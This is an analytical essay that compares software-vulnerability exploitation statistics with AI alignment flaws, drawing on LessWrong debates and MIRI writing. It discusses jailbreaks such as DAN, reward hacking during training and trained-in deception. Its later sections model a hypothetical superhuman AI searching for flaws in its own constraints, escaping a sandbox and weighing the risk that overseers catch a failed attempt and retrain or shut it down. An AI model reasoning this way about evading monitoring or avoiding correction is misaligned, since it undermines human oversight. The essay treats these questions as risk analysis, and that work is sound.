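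| Where the CVE appeared | Share seen in attacks |
|---|---|
| In an exploit kit | 75.7% |
| In the public archive Exploit-DB, but in no kit | 4.1% |
| In neither | 2.1% |

Kit sellers could choose from thousands of flaws with published demonstration code, but nearly all of them chose from the same short list. Severity doesn't explain the choice very well. The database rated 7,026 flaws at 9 or higher out of 10, and Symantec had seen attacks on at most 612 of those, or 8.7 percent. The kits probably explain part of the 75.7 percent, because every buyer gets an exploit without having to write it.

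Allodi and Massacci later proposed a general explanation, which they call the work-averse attacker: criminals won't build a new exploit while an old one still brings in enough. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, put this in mathematical form. Suppose that there are *N* target machines, that the attacker's current exploits work on a fraction θ of them, and that one more exploit would raise the fraction to θ′. The new exploit costs *C* to build, and each machine brings in revenue *r*. Owners patch their machines at a rate λ, and the attacker discounts future money at a rate δ. The best time to introduce the new exploit is then

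*T*\* = (1/δ) log [ *C*/*r* − (δ/(λ+δ)) (θ′ − θ) *N* ]

provided that the quantity in brackets is at least 1. The wait is longer when the exploit costs more and shorter when it opens up many new machines. If it works only on machines that the old exploit already opens, then θ′ = θ, the second term disappears, and the attacker waits longest. Two flaws in the same version of a program are on exactly the same machines. So the model predicts that attackers will use one flaw per version and ignore the rest, however many there are. With ordinary discount rates it also predicts a wait of at least 100 to 400 days between exploits.

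Allodi and colleagues tested this on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, followed for up to three years. They checked whether the second of each pair of successive attacks used the same flaw as the first, a flaw in another version of the same software, or a different flaw in the same version. Repeats of the same flaw dominated for every kind of software. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than another attack on the old one only after about 800 days. About 20 percent of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it.

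For Internet Explorer, attacks on a second flaw in the same version were more common than the model predicts. A single pair of flaws in version 7 caused the anomaly. The exploit code for one was a rearranged copy of the code for the other, with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to make. One pair of flaws is thin evidence, but it suggests that attackers had been leaving other flaws unused because of the work needed to exploit them.

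There are reasons for caution about the rest. The data cover criminals who attack large numbers of ordinary machines, and spies and other attackers who pick particular targets may behave differently. The results for servers were inconclusive. The main regressions explain only about 10 percent of the variation in how many machines an attack reaches. Allodi and colleagues also concede that other explanations fit the data. Perhaps the few people who can write good exploits are busy, or perhaps attackers have trouble finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The researchers doubt that exploit writers are so scarce, because criminals compete to sell exploits in active markets. Uncertainty about the explanation matters less for the comparison with AI, because an attacker with plenty of skill and willingness to work would not be held back in the same way, whichever of the two human attackers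 lack.

### Flaws on few machines, and attacks nobody saw

Owners patch vulnerable machines gradually. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which owners could take more than six months to patch 90 percent of them. Their model assumes that owners patch a constant proportion of the remaining machines in each period, so *N*θe^(−λ*t*) machines are still exposed after time *t*, where *N*θ is the number exposed at the start and λ is the patching rate. If owners patch 90 percent in six months, they will have patched 99 percent after a year. An attacker who needs months to build an exploit may find that most of the targets are already patched.

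In practice, more machines probably stay unpatched for a long time than this implies. Cyentia recorded many attacks on flaws more than ten years old, which would be hard to explain if almost no vulnerable machines were left. Patching usually makes a flaw much less valuable to attackers, but not worthless.

There is also some evidence that attackers exploit a larger share of the flaws in popular software. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues, 2017) reports two earlier results. One research group found that attackers had exploited 15 percent of the known flaws in Windows, Microsoft Office, Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader. Another found attacks on 1.3 percent of 5,865 vulnerabilities of many kinds from about a single year. Some of the twelvefold difference must come from the shorter period and from sensors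 that detect attacks on Windows machines best, so it overstates the effect of popularity. The Microsoft and Adobe programs were among the most widely installed in the world, yet attackers left 85 percent of their known flaws unused, so rarity can't be the main reason for those.

Gaps in sensor coverage also affect the economic studies. Symantec's list contained 1,277 exploited CVEs, about 2.6 percent of the database at the time. Allodi and Massacci note that it leaves out attacks by determined hackers on particular companies, and that Symantec may not detect attacks on old or rare software. Suciu and colleagues add that a Symantec dataset would miss exploits for Linux, which the company's products didn't cover. The several sensor networks behind EPSS recorded attacks on 6.4 percent of CVEs. EPSS also counts more generously, but some of the difference is probably due to attacks that a single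 vendor could not have seen. On this evidence, the exploited CVEs that go unseen amount to a few percent of all CVEs.

### Passwords and phishing

An attacker can get into a company without using a vulnerability. Many people use the same password for a shopping site and their work email, so a thief who has stolen the shop's customer passwords can try them at the customers' employers. Phishing gets passwords more directly. According to Grossman, most compromises still begin with phishing, reused passwords, forgotten systems left exposed to the internet, or vulnerabilities that are years old. He gives no data for this, but it is consistent with the work-averse model.

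Attackers divide their time between these methods and software exploits. A company with thousands of unpatched flaws may instead lose its data to someone who logged in with a valid password, so a low exploitation rate doesn't mean there is little crime. Grossman expects attackers to try a wider range of flaws once defenders have closed off what works now, and he would regard that as a sign of progress.

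### The decision rule

The economic accounts can be combined into one rule. An attacker uses a flaw when

*p* × *V* − *c* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *V* is what success is worth to this attacker. The cost *c* covers everything from writing the exploit to collecting the money. *A* is the net gain from the attacker's best other use of the same time and money, such as a phishing campaign or an exploit the attacker already has. Herley's profit condition is the special case in which *A* is zero, though he also considered the alternative. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes him as saying that an attacker whose labor-intensive attacks can't match the return of scalable ones "should change tactics".

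The following example uses invented numbers. There are five flaws, and the attacker's best alternative is worth 10.

| Flaw | Chance of success | Value | Cost | Net gain | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 70 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 40 | 15 | 5 | No |
| C | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | −30 | No |
| D | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | No |
| E (unreachable) | 0 | any | any | 0 or less | No |

Only A is more profitable than phishing, so the exploitation rate is one in five. B would be profitable, but less so than phishing. A successful attack through C would be worth as much as one through A, but C takes three times the work and usually fails. D is easy to exploit but offers almost no gain, as with a flaw in a program that few people use. E can't be exploited.

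The rate can change while the flaws stay the same. If better email filters and login checks cut the value of the best alternative from 10 to 4, B would become worth using and the rate would double to 40 percent. The rate also depends on who is attacking. An intelligence agency might value success through C at 300, for a net gain of 0.3 × 300 − 60 = 30, which would make C worth using. A single unusually motivated attacker can therefore raise the measured rate. Allodi and colleagues describe such differences among real criminals, contrasting web attackers, who are slow to adopt new exploits, with thieves who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards and quickly update their small set of methods.

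The rule is hard to test because outsiders can rarely observe any of its terms. If a flaw goes unused, someone can always say afterwards that the cost must have been too high. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study how attackers choose, describes the factors behind their economic decisions as unclear and unquantified. The rule therefore gets most of its support from predictions that could have failed, such as the prediction that attackers will mostly stick to one flaw per software version.

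If the rule is even roughly right, the exploitation rate depends on flaws and attackers jointly. Chance of success, value, cost and the best alternative all vary from one attacker to another, and an AI could differ from human criminals in every one of them. An attacker with cheap labor would start using flaws like C, and one with few alternatives would use B and D. One who cared about a particular machine would not mind that the software on it was rare. Only flaws like E would stay unused against any attacker whatever. (A flaw that an owner has properly patched is like E on that machine, though it may still be usable on the machine next to it.)

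The economic papers acknowledge their own limits. Herley notes that if an attack costs nothing, or the prize is infinitely valuable, the profit condition rules nothing out and the defender "can neglect no defense". In the model of Allodi and colleagues, the cost of a new exploit goes to zero for the all-powerful attacker whom security engineers traditionally assume. Nobody has measured the share of flaws that such an attacker would leave unexploited. On the ratings Suciu and colleagues collected, at least 27 percent of published vulnerabilities were usable by someone, about four times the highest measured exploitation rate, and the true figure could be much higher.

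## Whether alignment flaws are comparable to software vulnerabilities

All the rates given so far describe software, and the third step of the argument applies them to AI. Applying a rate from one class of things to another is reasonable when people can count the units in both classes and when similar processes produce and find those units. An insurer can use records of burglaries in houses to price cover for apartments because anyone can count apartments, builders fit them with much the same doors and locks, and the same burglars try the locks. The records would be little help in pricing cover against bad management, because nobody can count the instances of bad management in a company and so nobody can calculate a rate.

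### Counting alignment flaws

Some alignment flaws are ordinary software vulnerabilities. Developers often run an AI inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. A bug that lets the AI out of the sandbox is a software defect and could have its own CVE number. Apart from who the attacker is, the exploitation rate applies to this bug just as it does to any other.

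Trained dispositions are much harder to count than software vulnerabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot tends to break its rules when a user claims there is an emergency. One person might count this as a single flaw, another might count one for each of the 40 rules the trick defeats, and a third might count one for each of 10,000 wordings that work. If people have used five of those wordings in real attacks, all to break the same rule, the same events give an exploitation rate of 100 percent (1/1), 2.5 percent (1/40) or 0.05 percent (5/10,000), depending on the count.

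CVE counts are partly arbitrary too, as the Vulnerability Factory showed. Still, programmers mostly agree on what a single bug is, largely because one repair usually removes it. In *Security Mindset*, a practitioner writing as elspood describes testing one organization's software every year and reporting the same cross-site scripting flaw each time. The developers treated each attack text as a separate problem and kept writing longer filters to block the latest one, when the proper repair was to encode whatever the page displayed so that a browser couldn't run it as code. According to elspood, the industry needed a great many examples before people understood what the right repair was. Nobody yet knows the right repair for an unwanted disposition in an AI, so nobody knows whether a thousand successful tricks on a chatbot reveal one flaw or many.

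There is also no agreed test of whether a proposed alignment flaw is real. Alignment researcher Quintin Pope makes this point in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky's argument that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope says it is easy to find out whether someone has broken a computer system's security, whereas everyone disagrees about what a result in alignment means.

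One of his examples concerns "optimization demons", John Wentworth's name for patterns that might arise during training, exploit weaknesses in the training process and keep themselves going. A LessWrong user found an artificial setting in which gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small corrections, produced such a demon. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, which is still tiny compared with real networks, and got very different results. These were weak evidence that demons become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. People drew different conclusions from the two experiments, and it would be unclear whether to include this flaw in a catalogue of alignment flaws.

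### How the flaws arise

Pope also argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from computer security to be reliable. He lists operations that trained models tolerate but that would ruin most engineered systems.

Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and lose little performance, but changing the order of steps in a security procedure usually breaks it. For example, websites add a random string called a salt to each password before scrambling and storing it, so that two people with the same password get different results. Adding the salt after the scrambling makes the salt nearly useless.

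Skills can be combined by arithmetic. If θ₀ stands for the weights of a model (the numbers that training adjusts) and θ₁ for its weights after further training on some task, the difference τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ is a "task vector". A model with the weights

θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂

is good at both tasks, and subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task. Researchers can even join parts of separately trained models without retraining. Pope compares this to encrypting a message halfway with one algorithm and finishing with another. Doubling a model's size usually works with no other adjustment, and larger models learn faster and are more robust, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank of twice the size would explode.

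These results are good evidence that the two kinds of flaw have different origins. In lc's server program, one programmer forgot a length check at one place in the code. A disposition that survives reordering a model's layers can't depend on one exact part in the same way.

The layer-swapping experiments are weaker evidence that trained models have few flaws. They measure average performance after a blunt change, but an attacker chooses the worst case. A model could keep nearly all its accuracy when its layers are swapped and still fail completely on one carefully written input. Pope concedes something close to this when he says that ChatGPT kept the vast majority of ordinary conversations on the intended course but "quickly fails against a clever prompter". A critic of his position on LessWrong adds that researchers could not secure even simple handwritten-digit classifiers against deliberately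 altered images, and that superhuman Go programs lose to simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play. One of Pope's supporters replied that none of this is misalignment. That is fair, since losing at Go doesn't mean a program has the wrong goal. But a model also learns its constraints through training, so there is some reason to expect them to have similar gaps.

Several replies beneath the post defend the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. One commenter says that Pope mistakes it for a forecast of how hard alignment will be, when it is mainly about which questions come readily to mind, such as "how does this break?" Pope had joked that a parenting book based on security mindset would be terrible, and the same commenter, who lives with three small children, recommended that he look into childproofing. This defense seems right, but it doesn't support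 using exploitation rates as evidence about alignment, because looking for failures can be useful in alignment even if statistics on software failures are worthless there.

The commenter also doubts that methods which stop a chatbot from offending users would stop an AI that designs proteins from harming patients. Pope answers that developers could use the same method for proteins, training the model on human judgements of the proteins it designs. Whoever is right, the exchange suggests that researchers would need to show that even an exploitation rate measured on today's chatbots holds for later systems before applying it to them.

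Pope aims his argument at pessimists, but it does equal damage to an optimist who relies on security data. His own 5 percent doesn't depend on such data. It comes from his views about how training forms values. The effect on someone who does use exploitation rates can be put in a simple formula. Let *r* be the exploitation rate for software, *q* the estimate a person would make for alignment flaws with no software data at all, and *w* the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to the comparison. A simple combined estimate is

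*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *q*

With *r* at 6 percent and *q* at 50 percent, the estimate is 6 percent if the weight on the comparison, *w*, is 1, 28 percent if it is one-half, and about 46 percent if it is one-tenth. If Pope is right, *w* is small, and people's estimates stay close to where they started.

### Flaws nobody designed against

Elspood takes the opposite view and expects the maxim that a program has every failure its makers didn't design against to hold for AI too. Elspood used to require development teams to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing a way to misuse it, such as ordering 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, or paying minus $100 and asking for a refund. Most developers didn't think of such things unprompted, and features shipped with the corresponding holes.

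Elspood spent years trying to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, but found scalable ways to do it for only about 80 percent of those in web applications. The solutions mostly worked by taking abilities away from developers. For example, buffer overflows disappeared from web applications once programmers could no longer manage memory directly. Elspood doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits, and guesses that alignment is several orders of magnitude harder than software security.

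This claim is about whether flaws are present, and elspood concedes that "it is certainly possible to get lucky and not trigger" one. The exploitation rate effectively measures how often software owners get lucky. But elspood also guesses, without offering data, that only a few non-trivial programs could go a year under a million-dollar bug bounty (a standing reward for reported flaws) without a payout. If so, the owners' luck depends on how little anyone is offering for flaws, which agrees with the economic account of why attackers leave them alone.

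The maxim applies imperfectly to trained systems. A program has a length check only if a programmer writes one, but a trained model can acquire a safeguard that nobody wrote. In the comments, Pope cites research on the language model RoBERTa. After little initial training on general text, it memorized a small set of examples and took shortcuts. After more of this training, it generalized from the examples according to the rules of language, because the extra text had given it a sensible way to interpret them.

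Unwanted behavior can arise with just as little planning. Another commenter points out that in many reinforcement learning experiments, where a system learns by trial and reward, agents exploited errors in the simulator instead of doing their task. Pope holds that alignment usually has no adversary and regards the training process as neutral. One of his critics agreed that training involves no intent to deceive, but said it is still a search for whatever scores well, so developers have to choose the scoring method and the training data very carefully.

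That search differs from the way people find and use software flaws. A criminal who learns of a vulnerability still has to decide whether an attack is worth the trouble, and most of the time it isn't. Training has no such step, because when a behavior that exploits a defect in the scoring happens to occur, it earns reward, and the reward makes it more common. Low exploitation rates are therefore close to irrelevant for reward hacking during training. They are more relevant to the tricks that users play on chatbots, because those users have limited time and varied motives, much like the attackers in the CVE records.

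### Demonstrations and false alarms

Security culture may also exaggerate danger, in which case alignment pessimists have adopted its bias along with its method. lc gives several reasons for this besides the tendency to forget warnings that came to nothing. Alarming predictions raise the importance and pay of security researchers. The field attracts people who already believe that insecurity is a large social problem. Beginners are bad at predicting what defenders will do, so they keep inventing attacks that almost work. lc compares this to "seeing ghosts" in chess, when players who can't analyze a position imagine threats that aren't there.

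The remedy in lc's title, "POC or GTFO", is a social rule that nobody gets credit for a flaw until someone has demonstrated it, at least on a toy program. lc illustrates the rule with two versions of a conversation. In the first, a partygoer warns the developer of fingerd, an early network service, that the C programming language lets outsiders corrupt a program's memory. Neither has tried it, so they settle on a defense against an attack that wouldn't normally work. In the second, the developer insists on a demonstration, and the partygoer returns with a working exploit. They choose to make the stack (the area of memory that held the password) non-executable, which at least addresses the real mechanism. The internet goes down in both versions, and lc claims only that demonstrations let large groups of people build on confirmed failures and clear up misconceptions.

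The exploitation rate partly corrects the bias that worries lc, because it counts the flaws that never caused trouble. Alignment research has no such catalogue of flaws. If someone started one and included only demonstrated flaws, the relevant software figure would be the exploitation rate for vulnerabilities with published demonstrations. In the 2019 EPSS data, fewer than one CVE in ten had a published demonstration, and attackers were more than four times as likely to use one of those as a typical CVE. Requiring demonstrations would therefore shorten the list of alignment flaws and raise the rate that an optimist could fairly apply to it.

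Other LessWrong users object that it is reasonable to demand a demonstration only when someone claims to have found a specific flaw. If Alice tells Bob that his software has a particular vulnerability, he can reasonably ask her to prove it. But if Bob says he is 99.99999 percent sure his software has no critical vulnerability, Alice can doubt him without producing an exploit. She is claiming that his confidence is unjustified, not that she knows where a flaw is, so any example she gives is only an illustration.

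A skeptic replied that Alice's doubt is well founded only because so many people have claimed perfect software and been proved wrong, and that AI has no such history. Mozilla's developers treat Firefox crashes that show signs of memory corruption as security flaws without waiting for an exploit. Another participant said this is justified because researchers have turned tens of thousands of similar bugs into serious attacks. Mozilla is therefore relying on a base rate from a good reference class, which alignment lacks.

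A mathematical proof can also justify concern about a threat before there is a long record of failures. Cryptographers held a conference on defenses against quantum computers in 2006, when, as one commenter recalls, the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 × 5. They had a proof that a larger machine would break widely used codes, and alignment has no comparable proof. A later reviewer of lc's essay, who notes that nobody should want a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence, suggests softening the rule to "POC || admit you're unsure". That seems about right for alignment, and the softer rule counts as much against claiming a 99.5 percent chance of disaster as against Bob's seven nines.

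### Flaws that open further flaws

Even a perfect count of flaws would not show that some do far more damage than others. One programmer on LessWrong illustrates this with the C language. In most languages, the effects of a mistake tend to stay contained, and a crash rarely indicates a security problem. C lets a program write to memory through a pointer, a stored address, without checking that the address is valid. An attacker who can corrupt one pointer can use it to corrupt other data, including more pointers, and so extend the attack. In a web browser, an attacker who gains control of the process that draws pages can then attack the graphics driver and other processes it communicates with.

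The programmer borrows the word "supercritical" from nuclear chain reactions. Let *R* be the average number of new footholds that each foothold gives the attacker. If *R* is below 1, an attack that begins with one foothold yields on average

1 / (1 − *R*)

footholds in total, which is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the attack can keep growing until the attacker controls everything within reach. Defenders can make the first foothold rarer, for example by using languages that check every memory access, or they can lower *R* with measures such as ASLR and sandboxes. Not everyone accepts the distinction. Another user answered that any behavior the designers of a safety-critical system thought impossible is a serious warning, whatever the language, because it proves that they misunderstood the system.

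Alignment flaws probably include both kinds, those that stay local and those that spread. Pope mentions DAN, a popular prompt that got ChatGPT to ignore its rules. He says it didn't make the chatbot plot against humanity, and usually made it much dumber. That failure stayed local, but it had little room to spread because a chatbot in 2023 could do almost nothing except produce text. AIXI's flaw is clearly the kind that spreads. Its makers control it only through the reward channel, so once it seizes the channel, they can no longer correct it.

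A flaw in how an AI represents its values might also spread. One of Pope's critics worries that an AI will learn its values in terms of one picture of the world and later adopt a better picture, in which those values mean something else. Such a change could alter many of its values at once. Pope doubts that this is a real problem, and thinks that if it is, suitable training data could probably fix it fairly easily. Neither cites an experiment that would settle the question.

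Whether a flaw stays contained also depends on how similar separate systems are. Pope suggests that a training method that works 99 percent of the time could be made nearly perfect by training several models and having them check one another. If three models each had an independent 1 percent chance of bad values, the chance that at least two would have them is about 0.03 percent. But he also argues in the same post that models trained in similar ways on similar data turn out similar, and that most powerful models will learn from the same stock of human text. Similar models are likely to share flaws. If all three always went wrong together, the chance would stay at 1 percent, and comparing their behavior would not expose the problem because they would agree.

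The programmer who described the chain reaction proposes the market price of a working set of exploits as a rough measure of progress in software security, and believes that this measure has improved over a decade. The nearest equivalents for AI are still only ideas. One is how hard a system can search for the best example of a concept before it finds something that fits the definition but not the intention. Another is how much control a process inside an AI would need before it could take over the training that produced it. CVE entries have crude severity ratings, but a list of alignment flaws would mix harmless quirks with flaws that disable every other constraint, and for now nobody could reliably tell them apart.

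## The objection that a superhuman AI would search for its own flaws

Estimating how many alignment flaws would be used requires knowing who the attacker is, even with a perfect list of the flaws, and every measured exploitation rate comes from human attackers. The main objection is strongest if the attacker is a superhuman AI that wants something its constraints forbid. Such an AI, if one ever existed, would differ from a criminal in several ways, nearly all of which would raise the share of flaws worth using.

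### How it would differ from a criminal

A superhuman AI could search for its own flaws at little cost. Under the decision rule, attackers use a flaw when *p* × *V* − *c* > *A*, and most of the cost *c* is the time of skilled people. An AI could run many copies of itself, and a program doesn't tire of a search unless somebody designs it to. Nate Soares makes this point in a 2017 MIRI talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using the example of a machine whose job is to fill a cauldron. A person would get bored of looking for better ways to fill it, but the machine can keep looking. The cost wouldn't be quite zero, though, because computing time is expensive and the AI's makers control it. An AI that had to hide its search could use only unmonitored computing time.

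It would also have no easier victim to turn to. A criminal who can't get into one company tries another, but an AI can't get out of its own sandbox by breaking into somebody else's, so *A* is close to zero. If its makers fixed one flaw, its alternatives would mostly be other flaws in the same constraints. The entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes how the search may find a similar route that serves a goal equally well when the makers block the first one.

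Criminals have to work out which victims are worth attacking, and Herley showed that this alone rules out most attacks. An AI would already know which system it wanted to defeat, and it could keep trying. Yudkowsky thinks people regularly fail to imagine an opponent who keeps trying. He gives the example of a beginner who invents a cipher by combining a message with a repeated password. The beginner pictures an attacker who sees a jumble of bits and gives up, but a determined attacker would break the cipher easily. In the early 1970s Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme he thought no government could crack, and years later he found it in textbooks as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

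Human experience with penetration testing supports the point about persistence. Some companies pay testers to break into their systems. Criminals mostly leave the same kinds of systems alone, but practitioners say that a skilled team of testers with enough time and no artificial limits nearly always gets in.

The AI might know its target better than most criminals, who see theirs from outside. It could have read its makers' research and the manuals for the software that confines it, and it might work on the company's network every day. It could know much less about its own mind, because a neural network has no obvious way to inspect its own weights, just as people can't inspect their own neurons by thinking.

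Finally, it might find flaws that people cannot. Yudkowsky gives some arithmetic for this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a philanthropist called Amber and a security professional called Coral. A program takes one kilobyte of input, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the average wait for a bad one is

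10²⁴⁰⁰ / (10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁹) = 10²²⁹¹ seconds

and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The flaw would never appear by accident, but someone who understood the program might construct a bad input directly. An AI that understood programs better than any person could presumably reach some inputs that no person would.

### The five flaws again

The invented example of five flaws illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the AI's costs are a hundredth of the criminal's, its best alternative is worth nothing, and everything else stays the same.

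| Flaw | *p* × *V* | Cost | Net gain | Worth using for the AI? | For the criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.20 | 89.80 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20 | 0.15 | 19.85 | Yes | No |
| C | 30 | 0.60 | 29.40 | Yes | No |
| D | 4 | 0.03 | 3.97 | Yes | No |
| E (unreachable) | 0 | any | 0 or less | No | No |

The share of flaws worth using rises from one in five to four in five. Neither change alone produces the full increase. If using a flaw took little effort but the alternative were still worth 10, the AI would use A, B and C. If the alternative disappeared but using a flaw took as much effort as it takes a human, the AI would use A, B and D.

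The AI could profitably use four in five of the flaws, but it might get everything it wanted from A and never use the others. The recorded exploitation rate would then be the same as for the criminal. If the makers fixed A, though, the AI would move on to C, while the criminal would go back to phishing.

If an AI wants nothing its constraints forbid, exploiting any of the flaws has zero value to it. Every net gain is then negative, so the AI uses none of the flaws, however capable it is. The same five flaws have now given exploitation rates of 20, 80 and 0 percent, with only the attacker changing between cases.

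A very weak motive would have nearly the same effect as a strong one. If the AI valued success at 3 percent of what the criminal does, the net gains from flaws A to D would be 2.5, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.09, so all four would still be worth using. Human attackers neglect flaws that offer them only a little, but an attacker that could exploit them with almost no effort would still have reason to do so, at least if a failed attempt did it no harm.

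### Harmless flaws in combination

The table treats each flaw separately, which understates what a good attacker can do. In his MIRI talk, Soares imagines a program with a dozen vulnerabilities, none of them a real problem in ordinary use. An intelligent attacker might find all twelve and chain them into a break-in that none of them would allow alone. A reviewer who considers the flaws one at a time has 12 cases to check, but there are 4,083 ways to combine two or more of them, even ignoring order.

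A flaw like E can also become usable when combined with another flaw. In the earlier illustration, nobody could overflow the password space because another part of the program discarded long messages. A second flaw that switched off this length check would make the overflow possible. So a flaw like E is permanently safe only if whatever makes it unreachable is itself sound.

Some flaws look harmless only because nobody has thought of a use for them. Yudkowsky quotes a story from the computer scientist Ed Felten about companies that sent automatic emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They must have assumed that any replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, including bounced messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

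Felten advises fixing harmless-looking flaws without waiting to work out how they could cause harm, since the person who works it out may be cleverer than you. That is good advice for a designer, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often such flaws turn out to matter. Most companies that used the address presumably lost nothing.

### Powerful search without hostility

Just after the passage about the dozen vulnerabilities, Soares says his concern is that an AI searches a huge space of possible actions for whatever scores highest on its objective. The highest scores tend to lie at extremes, where designers have thought least about how the system will behave. The danger therefore doesn't come entirely from hostile motives, although the case with every value at zero might suggest that it does. Soares isn't worried in that passage about AI systems acting as adversaries. He thinks we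 would lose a contest of wits with an arbitrarily intelligent enemy, and that the purpose of alignment research is to keep the enemy from arising.

Here is a simple illustration with invented numbers. A planner can choose among a million plans, and an error in its objective gives ten of them absurdly high scores. The planner draws *n* plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. The chance that it carries out one of the ten bad plans is

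1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

which is about 1 percent for a thousand draws, 63 percent for a hundred thousand and more than 99.99 percent for a million. The flaw is the same each time and the planner has no wish to harm anyone. It exploits the flaw more reliably only because it searches harder.

In one real case, two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a very weak search to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. The search was a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best. The winning design did not use the chip's capacitor, which an engineer would have used. Instead, it used tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back. The physical world contained more solutions than the designers had pictured, and Soares notes that the algorithm might have behaved as intended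 in a simulation.

In the decision rule, *V* should therefore stand for whatever a flaw adds to the system's score, whether or not the system wants to defeat a constraint. The radio trick had a high *V* for an algorithm with no motives. An AI would have *V* = 0 for every flaw only if no flaw offered a better way to reach its objective, which is a much stronger condition than good will. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral similarly tells Amber that the optimization matters more than the adversary.

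Soares applies the same reasoning to trained constraints in *Deep Deceptiveness*. Suppose developers train an AI not to deceive them. If deception would serve the AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and the training doesn't change it. As the AI gets better at using helpful facts in general, its skills will tend to combine in ways that use this one too, even if no single step looks deceptive. *Truth and Advantage* gives the example of an AI that has learned to avoid thinking about taking advantage of the Earth's roundness. Once it thinks in more abstract terms, it may use the fact without ever having the thought it learned to avoid. Both examples are thought experiments that assume the forbidden act would serve the AI's objectives.

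Other researchers doubt that capable AIs will push toward extremes in this way. An AI that is unsure exactly what people want has a reason to avoid extreme options, because each is good under only a few of the goals people might have. An AI that learns from human behavior may also pick up human caution. If so, the planner that always takes the top-scoring plan is a poor model of the AIs people will build, and searching more options would not necessarily increase the risk. Security statistics have no bearing on this disagreement, which is about how future AIs will choose.

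The MIRI dialogue concludes from this that designers should never run a search that would harm them if it found something. For example, Yudkowsky once discussed an AI that might improve itself overnight, and the other person thought rapid improvement unlikely. He replied that the system should be safe either way. It could stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to approve more. By this standard, an optimist who relies on a low exploitation rate is running a dangerous search and betting that it will find nothing. The bet could still be a good one, because the rule applies however unlikely the search is to find something.

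### Limits on what skill can do

Some versions of the objection assume that a superhuman AI could get through any defense. Coral, who otherwise speaks for the pessimists, disagrees. She says that if a system has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter that the enemy has an IQ of 160 and the designer 140. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which humans can play perfectly, so even a perfect player can only draw against a competent human.

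The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* takes the same idea further. It argues that many problems have no shortcut and that cleverness can't replace missing data. Doctor Who can always think his way out of trouble because the scriptwriters provide a way out. On this view, most problems don't have vastly better solutions that people have overlooked.

The usual reply is that real systems are rarely as closed as a game on paper. A tic-tac-toe program that could use its own transistors as a radio might reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Bird and Layzell's algorithm found something close to the radio trick by accident. *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win at chess that the rules don't mention, such as drugging the opponent or moving pieces while nobody is looking. *Rich domain* calls a domain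 rich if its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search, and its known rules don't let anyone set firm limits on what could happen.

These replies show that people can easily be wrong about which flaws are unreachable, but not how many are reachable. For software, the ratings that Suciu and colleagues collected imply that at most 73 percent of published flaws had no functional exploit, and a superhuman attacker would find exploits for some of those too. Nobody has a comparable figure for alignment flaws. *Rich domain* says that safety work has to *assume* a mind able to use the tiniest loophole. Engineers often make worst-case assumptions like this, but a 99.5 percent forecast doesn't follow from one.

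### Trial and error under observation

Attackers make mistakes. lc's imagined attacker started with the wrong idea and needed eight weeks to get the exploit working. A criminal can make such mistakes on a private copy of the software, where nobody sees them. An AI could do the same with a copy of its sandbox, if it had one and somewhere to run it. It would have a much harder time rehearsing against secret monitoring, or against the judgement of the people who read its logs.

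Let *L* be what the AI loses if its makers notice a failed attempt and retrain it or shut it down. If they notice every failure, it should use a flaw only when

*p* × *V* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *A*

Suppose that *L* is 50 in the example, and that the AI still needs almost no effort and has no alternative. The net gain from A is still 84.8, but B falls to −5.15, C to −5.6 and D to −6.03. Only A is worth using, so the rate is back to one in five. If the makers notice only one failure in ten, the expected loss shrinks to a tenth and all four flaws become worth using again. Needing little effort helps the AI much less when the expected loss from each failure is large, and that loss depends on how well the makers watch.

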